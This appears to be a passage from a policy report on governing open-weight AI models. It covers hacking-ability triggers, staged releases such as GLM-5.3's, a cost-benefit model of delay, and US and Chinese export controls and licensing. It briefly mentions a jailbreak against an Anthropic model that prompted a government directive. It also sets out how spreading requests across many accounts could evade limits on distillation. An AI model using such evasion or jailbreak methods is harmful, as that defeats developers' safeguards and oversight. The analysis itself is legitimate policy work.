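| Dangerous level | Success in 50 percent of attempts | A score equal to the experts' |
| Margin | 20 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Trigger | Success in at least 3 of 10 attempts | A score no more than 10 points below the experts' |
| Response | Hold back the weights for four months while defenders use a hosted version | Hold back the weights until a second institute has repeated the test |

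The hacking test resembles The Last Ones, the simulation that Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts in July 2026. K3 would not have set off this trigger, but the two most reliable closed models, which completed it six and seven times, would have if their developers had planned to publish the weights.

With only ten attempts, chance affects whether a model sets off the trigger. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent has a 7 percent chance of setting it off. The test has a 5 percent chance of missing a model that succeeds half the time, and a 38 percent chance of missing one exactly at the 30 percent threshold. More attempts would separate safe models from dangerous ones more reliably, but a model close to the threshold would still be hard to classify.

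The margin comes from a subtraction:

trigger level = dangerous level − what others could add after release

The right margin depends on the field and on what the testers have already tried. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for misuse, its biology scores rose sharply, but its hacking scores barely changed. The margin has to cover what better data and future methods could add. It also has to cover the effect of retraining, unless the testers measured a copy they had already retrained.

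Deciding in advance how to respond to test results makes a bad result harder to explain away. By the time the company gets the scores, it has a launch date and customers waiting, and it will be tempted to conclude that the test was unfair.

### Why open models may need lower thresholds

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.ai judges a planned release on four dimensions:

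- Deployment environment: where people will use the model, and under what rules and oversight.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and flaws in the model itself.
- Enabling capability: what the model can do once a well-resourced adversary has altered it.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for instance because companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders.

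A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. A model could therefore be too dangerous to release one year but acceptable the next if defences improved.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should cross the threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Suppose an ability would let 100 attackers succeed if nobody stopped them, and a hosting company's filters and account checks would stop 80 of them. The closed model would lead to 20 successful attacks and the open model to 100. If 20 is the most society can accept, the open model has to be weak enough that no more than 20 attackers would succeed without those safeguards.

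The size of this adjustment depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. If they stopped only 20 of the 100 attackers, the two thresholds would be much closer together. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people can override a hosted model's safeguards when a company lets customers fine-tune the model.

A lower threshold makes sense for a model tested in its published form, because others will alter it later. If testers have already altered the model, lowering the threshold for that reason would count the same danger twice. Some reduction would still be justified, because nobody can monitor the people who use an open model.

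Societal resilience is harder to apply to an open release than the framework suggests. Published weights become available in every country at once, including those whose hospitals run old software and have no security staff. A threshold based on American or Chinese defences could be too high for much of the world.

The framework then sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
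|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards | Publish the weights with documentation, then watch for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protections | Release in stages, give access only to approved users, or host the model while deciding |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after publication, only defences outside the model remain.

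The framework has no formula for combining the four dimensions, so developers must make a holistic judgement. This is understandable, since nobody has reliable numbers for most of the dimensions, but two reviewers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer planning a launch has an obvious incentive to choose the green one.

### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Tse and colleagues' main example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026. Z.ai helped write the framework, so the example is partly the company's account of its own conduct. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai would publish the weights about two weeks after the launch, once it had finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety publicly as a reason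 for delaying open weights.

GLM-5.3 deserved some caution. According to Z.ai's model card, it was only slightly better than Kimi K3, the best earlier open model, at finding known software flaws, scoring 84.5 percent against 80.0 on the CyberGym test. It was much better at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 32.2 for K3 and 78.0 for Anthropic's best model. Nobody outside the company had verified these figures at launch, but if they are right, publishing GLM-5.3 gave attackers something that no earlier open model had offered.

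Accounts differ on how the release was staged. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings before wider access opened through the API. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, which quotes Z.ai's launch post, lists the API, the company's subscription plan and its programming tool as the initial ways to use the model. Both may be partly right. Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, so paying customers may have had the general model while only partners had those functions.

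That limit could not have outlasted the release of the weights unless Z.ai removed the functions from the published version. Of the protections that Baptista and Chen describe, only the training to refuse malicious tasks stays with the published model. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the published model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

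IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that Z.ai kept to its schedule. noze counted 94,403 recorded downloads of the model by 2 September. The licence requires some hosting companies above a certain revenue to undergo a security review, but this doesn't stop a criminal from running the model privately.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still holding back the main model. Holding back the main model would have achieved less if the smaller one had much of the same hacking ability.

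GLM-5.3 is an incomplete example of a yellow-zone release. A staged release that ends with public weights makes sense only if something changes before the weights are released, such as a reassuring test result or the repair of a large number of flaws. Z.ai announced the length of the delay before the evaluation was over, and its model card includes no results from it. Outsiders therefore can't tell which finding, if any, would have made the company wait longer.

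The delay was also short for defenders. Z.ai said that its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, about nine per project. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a single flaw before publishing the details. Two weeks was enough to warn many of the projects, but probably not enough for them to write fixes and for users to install them.

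### Release now, wait or never release

How long a delay should last depends on what it costs and what defenders can do in that time. In an example with invented numbers, a new model's open weights would be worth $60 million a month to the public, while hosted access alone would be worth $20 million. Once the weights were released, attackers would cause $150 million of damage a month until defenders fixed the flaws the model can exploit, which would take four months, and $30 million a month after that. The hosted version's filters would block attackers, and newer models would make this one obsolete after two years.

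| Choice | Benefits | Damage | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $1,440 million | $1,200 million | $240 million |
| Wait four months while defenders fix flaws | $1,280 million | $600 million | $680 million |
| Never publish the weights | $480 million | None | $480 million |

Waiting costs the public $160 million in benefits and prevents $600 million of damage, so it beats immediate release by $440 million. But this advantage depends on defenders using the time to make fixes. If they fixed nothing until attacks began, the four worst months would come later. Waiting would then be worth $200 million, slightly less than immediate release.

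The case for delay is weaker if a closed model with the same abilities is already available. Suppose one came out two months ago. Defenders have already done half of their work, so only two months of delay would be useful. If attackers who get around the closed model's filters already cause $50 million of damage a month, a two-month delay would prevent $200 million of damage and forgo $80 million in benefits. The net gain from waiting would fall from $440 million to $120 million.

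A rival's equally capable open model can remove the case for restricting a release. If the rival publishes today, attackers will use its model and the damage will happen anyway. Suppose this developer's model is still worth an extra $30 million a month to users as a download, or $10 million as a hosted service. A four-month delay would then cost $80 million and prevent no damage. If the developer instead expected the rival's model in two months, it should still wait until then, because waiting would prevent $300 million of damage and cost $80 million.

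Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, which strengthens the case for waiting when nobody knows how dangerous the model is. Leaving hacking aside, suppose the same model has a 10 percent chance of having an undiscovered ability that would cause $5 billion of harm if the weights came out. Publishing now has an expected value of $940 million ($1,440 million minus a tenth of $5 billion), compared with $480 million for never publishing. A developer choosing only between these two options would publish.

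Waiting four months for a test that always finds such an ability is worth more than either:

0.9 × $1,280 million + 0.1 × $480 million = $1,200 million

The developer publishes the weights in the nine cases out of ten where the test finds nothing, and keeps the model hosted in the tenth. Waiting is worthwhile here if the test would catch a dangerous model at least 38 percent of the time. A closed developer gains less from waiting because it can launch now and withdraw the model if it later learns the model is dangerous, whereas an open developer can't withdraw weights it has already published.

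### Objections to triggers

Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A model that completes a simulated attack three times in ten is barely more dangerous than one that succeeds twice in ten, yet only the first would set off the example trigger. Developers may also aim to stay just below the threshold. Thresholds based on size are especially crude. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several tests, although only the older model was large enough to meet the legal definition of a dual-use foundation model.

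These are good reasons to base thresholds on ability instead of size and to respond mildly near a threshold, for example with further testing, but weak reasons to have no threshold at all. Officials who decide case by case still set a threshold in effect, and they set it after they know whose product it affects.

The timing of the evidence is a more serious problem. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model. A government can reduce this problem by setting a trigger for open models as soon as a closed model shows a new ability, though it may have only a few months before open models catch up.

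NTIA's demand for significant evidence suits a permanent ban better than a short delay. In the worked example, delaying a harmless model for four months costs $160 million and banning it costs $960 million, so a government should need much less evidence for the delay. If it demands the same proof for both, the proof will usually arrive too late for a delay, the cheapest measure, to be useful.

Delay also keeps the model from some of the people who defend networks. Z.ai argued that small security teams and developers of free software should not have to depend on a few closed companies. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in supports that argument.

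Early hosted access answers part of the objection. Z.ai started a programme that lets open-source maintainers have one of its models scan their code for flaws, according to Axios. Maintainers don't need the weights for that, but a company investigating a break-in may, because it can't always send stolen files or customer records to an outside service. A government that asks for a delay should therefore make sure that early access isn't limited to large companies.

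Finally, a delay could be extended indefinitely, because there is always another test to run or another hospital that hasn't updated its software. In the worked example on hacking, delay stops being worthwhile after the fourth month, when each further month costs $40 million in lost benefits and prevents only $30 million of damage. A rule could give each delay a fixed end date and require the government to present new evidence to extend it.

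Temporary restrictions work less well for biology, where better defences could take years to build. A restriction on a model that could help someone start a pandemic might last indefinitely, and its supporters should admit that. The government could still review it whenever defences improve or another open model acquires the same ability.

### What would change people's minds

People on each side say evidence should decide, but they ask for different kinds. The companies that signed the July letter in defence of open weights want protections based on demonstrated harm, so a rise in serious attacks that investigators traced to an open model should change their minds. Amodei wants tests before release, so a model that passes thorough testing should satisfy him. Tse and colleagues would consider higher thresholds if the open community proved good at finding and countering threats. They omit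 the loss of human control over AI from their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, but would add it if such evidence appeared.

Three days after GLM-5.3 launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with such models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that such warnings may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome on ExploitBench in the British and American tests. But K3's results are weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 22 points higher on that benchmark in Z.ai's own tests.

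Attackers' behavior since the weights came out would be better evidence. Investigators could compare how quickly attackers exploited newly repaired flaws before and after September 2026, and record how often GLM-5.3 was found on the machines involved. No change after a year would count against Brockman's warning. A sharp increase in speed linked to the model would be the demonstrated harm that the letter's signatories ask for. This comparison can't settle the argument about biological weapons, because the first demonstrated harm there might be an epidemic.

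## Which restrictions could be enforced?

Whether a restriction works depends mostly on who holds the weights when a government acts, and whether that government has power over the holder. In late October 2026, Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro but had not yet released the weights, so a delay was still possible. If American testers had concluded then that the model was too dangerous to publish, no American law could have made Moonshot wait, because the company is in Beijing. The US government would have had more power over Amazon, an American company, before Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December.

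### Export controls and published technology

Export controls require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technical information abroad. The American rules, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can also require a licence to give such information to a foreigner inside the United States.

These controls do not cover published technology. Under BIS's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This includes material the general public can get online, according to a summary by Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory. Weights that anyone can download and pass on therefore appear to qualify. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Chinese legal scholars read the American rules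 the same way.

Despite the exemption, BIS still controls some published encryption software, and computer files that let a machine make a gun. It could make another exception for the weights of dangerous models. An American developer would then need a licence to post them, and Hugging Face might need one to keep sending a Chinese model's weights to users abroad. But those users could still get the weights from ModelScope.

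The only American control written specifically for model weights did not apply to open models. The Biden administration, in its last days in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, this threshold was about twice the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the rule also covered advanced models trained abroad on American-controlled hardware, unless their developers published the weights. So a foreign company could have needed permission to send its weights to one business partner but not to publish them. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect.

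### The June 2026 directive

The order that led Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline was an export control. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner, anywhere, could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the requirement covered even the company's own foreign employees.

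Officials were worried about a jailbreak. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the warning came from an Amazon researcher. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. The government never published the letter, so outsiders could not properly judge whether its reason was good.

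The legal basis was also new. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

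The government soon eased its restrictions. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, a second letter on 26 June let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards.

A similar letter to Amazon before Ergo's release might have had a firmer legal basis, since posting a file for foreigners to download looks more like an ordinary export than answering their questions does. Amazon could have replied that posting the weights publicly would exempt them. A letter sent after the release would have achieved almost nothing.

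Even successful export controls would be poorly suited to making open releases safer. Just Security argues that developers would have to check who each user was, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse within the United States, where users need no export licence.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at chokepoints, meaning items that have no easy substitute and come from a few suppliers the government can reach. The unpublished weights of an American model meet this standard, because one company holds them. Advanced chips mostly do too, though Chinese companies make weaker ones. Published weights do not meet it at all, because anyone with a copy can make more. Khawam's argument is sound, but it implies that the US government has little direct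 control over open models, because most of the leading ones come from China.

### Licences to publish

Under a licensing law, a developer would need permission to give its weights to anyone, including Americans. US courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official approval before people can publish speech. But Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech.

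The closest precedents concern encryption. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, learned he would need a licence to publish his encryption program. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him because programmers use source code to exchange ideas and the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

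In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but told the lower court to apply a more lenient test than strict scrutiny because code is functional as well as expressive. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that the policy debates after these lawsuits established that governments can control intangible code. But neither case ended with a final ruling on how far such controls could go.

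Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is, because programmers read source code, while people don't read a model's 2.8 trillion weights to learn what its developer thinks. But researchers do study weights to understand how models work, and a developer's choices shape what a model writes. A court might give weights some protection but still allow a narrow restriction based on strong evidence of what a model can do.

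Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The classic protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The Court required the censor to decide quickly, and to go to court and prove its case if it wanted to ban a film. Under the same rules, a developer could publish a model if a 30-day review ended without a decision, and the government would need a judge's approval for a longer ban.

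This is a sensible precaution. If a court later decided that weights were speech, it might strike down a scheme without these protections just when the government needed it. However, the government would have to show a judge its evidence, which might include classified details about weapons.

Licensing would be no easier to enforce against Moonshot than an export control. The US government could instead punish Americans who downloaded the model, but they have speech rights even if Moonshot does not. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. But in 2025 it upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market, relying on the government's concern about data collection. That concern applies to a Chinese chatbot, but much less to weights that an American runs on a private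 computer.

### Removing a model from hosts and clouds

If a law required it, Hugging Face could delete a model from its site within minutes. But noze counted about 94,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 within weeks. If one download in a thousand were kept, about 94 copies would survive the deletion. If each owner had a 5 percent chance of posting the model again, there would be a 99 percent chance that at least one did.

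Removal would still hinder casual users, who would have to find another source and trust that nobody had tampered with the files. At 8 bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would take more than two and a half days to download at 100 megabits per second, so few people would share it for fun, but a small model is much easier to copy.

A government could also ban cloud companies from running a particular model. This would make the largest models harder to use, because few people own suitable hardware. But the Manhattan Institute points out that any company with servers can offer a published model to its customers, and a national ban would not affect foreign hosts.

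A hosting ban could reduce oversight if it led a fraud gang to leave a host that filters requests and run the model itself on servers that nobody inspects. Requiring hosts to block dangerous requests would therefore often be better than forbidding them to offer the model.

### Keeping Chinese models out of government

The narrower China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and out of government purchases. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced it on 1 October 2026, and the House sent it to the Oversight and Government Reform Committee, according to MeriTalk.

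Agencies and their suppliers have to follow purchasing rules, so such a ban would be fairly easy to enforce against anyone who admits to using a Chinese model. Detecting undisclosed use is harder. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) notes that Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An agency buying such a product would have to know which model it was built on, or pay someone to compare the weights.

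The ban would protect government systems from hidden flaws in Chinese models, but it would not stop criminals from using those models. It also would not apply to most private companies. Uren cites OpenRouter figures showing that 60 percent of American requests there in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The House report he discusses found that Airbnb and DoorDash were using such models too.

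### Chips and distillation

Limits on chips apply much earlier, while a developer is still training its model. American export controls already restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power, and that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold in American state laws, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

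Chip controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but those developers still make most of the leading open models. The controls also slow harmless models as much as dangerous ones. Cheung and Wang argue that China's shortage of computing power is one reason its government supports open weights, because outside developers improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. The controls may therefore have encouraged the open releases that worry US officials.

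Limits on distillation would bar developers from training their models on the answers of American ones. Companies with closed models can block suspicious accounts and cap how much each customer uses. But if a developer needed five million answers and spread the requests over 5,000 accounts for 30 days, each account would make about 33 requests a day, roughly as many as a busy programmer might make. Better checks on customers would make this more expensive but wouldn't rule it out.

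The US government could also punish a developer afterwards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has floated sanctions for distillation, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that the White House considered putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a list of organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. The article describes this as effectively cutting off American access to their models, which is probably an overstatement, because someone who downloads published weights supplies nothing to the developer. A listing would mainly make it harder for Moonshot to get American technology, although it might also deter cautious customers.

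Governments would also need a convincing case for sanctions. According to GZERO Media, Moonshot denied distilling American models, and several researchers doubted that the accusation was technically plausible. Many of the companies that defended open weights in July use distillation themselves, and CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that the group said officials should not confuse the technique with unlawful misappropriation.

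### Is Beijing closing the door?

The Chinese government has authority over developers that American law can't reach. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). On 17 July, President Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage open source, but in the same speech called for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure.

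At a meeting organised by a Chinese court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing of Nankai University had already proposed combining these aims through three levels of control. Developers would file paperwork for basic open models and undergo a security assessment for frontier ones. As a rule, they would not publish technology that affected national security.

The government's own draft, released on 16 October, would require an export licence for a model's weights and other core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions: it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, it has at least 2 trillion weights, or it ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities (Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026). ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had met the first condition by 20 October, and only four had met the second. The draft would also ban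 the export of some AI tools for generating malicious code.

Like the American rules, the draft exempts technology that is already public. The ministry says that new open-source releases might qualify for "automatic authorization", which suggests that the controls cover them, since they would otherwise need no authorisation. The Chinese government may want to allow most releases while keeping the power to refuse one.

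Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the size threshold, on 4 November, 19 days after the draft appeared. The licence requirement was not yet in force, as public comments were open until 15 November. Developers already had to register some exports, but it is unclear whether this covered an open release. ChinaTalk had noted that the draft gave companies a reason to rush to release large models before the final rules.

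The thresholds could also miss dangerous models. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, yet the model has 753 billion weights and its training presumably took far fewer than 10^26 operations. Only the top-ten condition could cover it, and ChinaTalk points out that rankings often differ from one another.

Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba has already launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights, and that Tencent has reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model. But safety may not have been Alibaba's main reason. Cheung and Wang describe a January dispute inside the company, in which technical staff wanted to publish weights in full while managers cared more about revenue from hosted access.

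*A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS Insights, 2026) describes the draft as a potential shift away from China's long support for open models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of open models, but isn't doing so now. Her reading fits the evidence better so far, because Moonshot still published its best model. But Beijing may tighten its policy as models improve. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models like Mythos are risky, China won't want them to be open either.

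### The countries that depend on open models

The June directive gave many countries a new reason to want open weights. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn ...", it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it, according to National Law Review. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with frontier ability and no risk of export controls.

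Singapore's national AI programme had already built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. If China stopped publishing weights, Singapore could keep using and altering the version it has, but would have to find another source of improvements. An old model may be good enough to translate documents for years, but it would be less useful for defending a network against attackers with newer models.

Beijing's draft would change the kind of access foreign users get to Chinese models, as well as the amount. Akin reports that the controls would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad, but not using it through an API or an app. A bank in India might then be able to rent the model from a Chinese company but not run it privately. The bank would lose the independence that made open weights attractive, and Beijing would gain its own way to cut off access. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could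 affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam expects the proposal to create uncertainty for Indian businesses.

Lawfare compares this dependence to Ethiopia's reliance on Chinese telephone equipment, where it took the government years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. Switching models is usually easier than replacing a telephone network, though a country would have to rebuild and retest anything it had adapted to the old model.

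These drawbacks are a good reason to keep restrictions narrow and temporary, but not to reject them all, because the same countries would suffer from attacks by people using dangerous models. A government that delayed a release could offer foreign hospitals and researchers hosted access in the meantime. After June 2026, though, those users might reasonably doubt that an American service would remain available.

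### Whom each tool can reach

| Tool | American developers | Foreign developers | Weights already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Strong over closed models; legally uncertain for a planned open release | Weak, except through American technology | Almost no effect while published technology is exempt |
| A US licence to publish | Strong, if it survives a free-speech challenge | Weak if they only upload weights | No effect on existing copies |
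| Limits on hosts and clouds | Moderate, because they make a model harder to distribute and run | Moderate in countries that enforce them | Some effect on casual users and very large models |
| Public purchasing bans | None under the China FIREWALL Act, unless their products use Chinese models | Loss of government customers | Fewer copies in government; no effect on criminals |
| Chip controls | Little direct effect | Slower and costlier training | Little effect, except on running the largest models in restricted countries |
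| Limits on distillation | Depends on contracts and company policy | Some delay, if closed companies detect it | None |
| China's draft export controls | None | Potentially strong over Chinese developers | None, because public technology is exempt |
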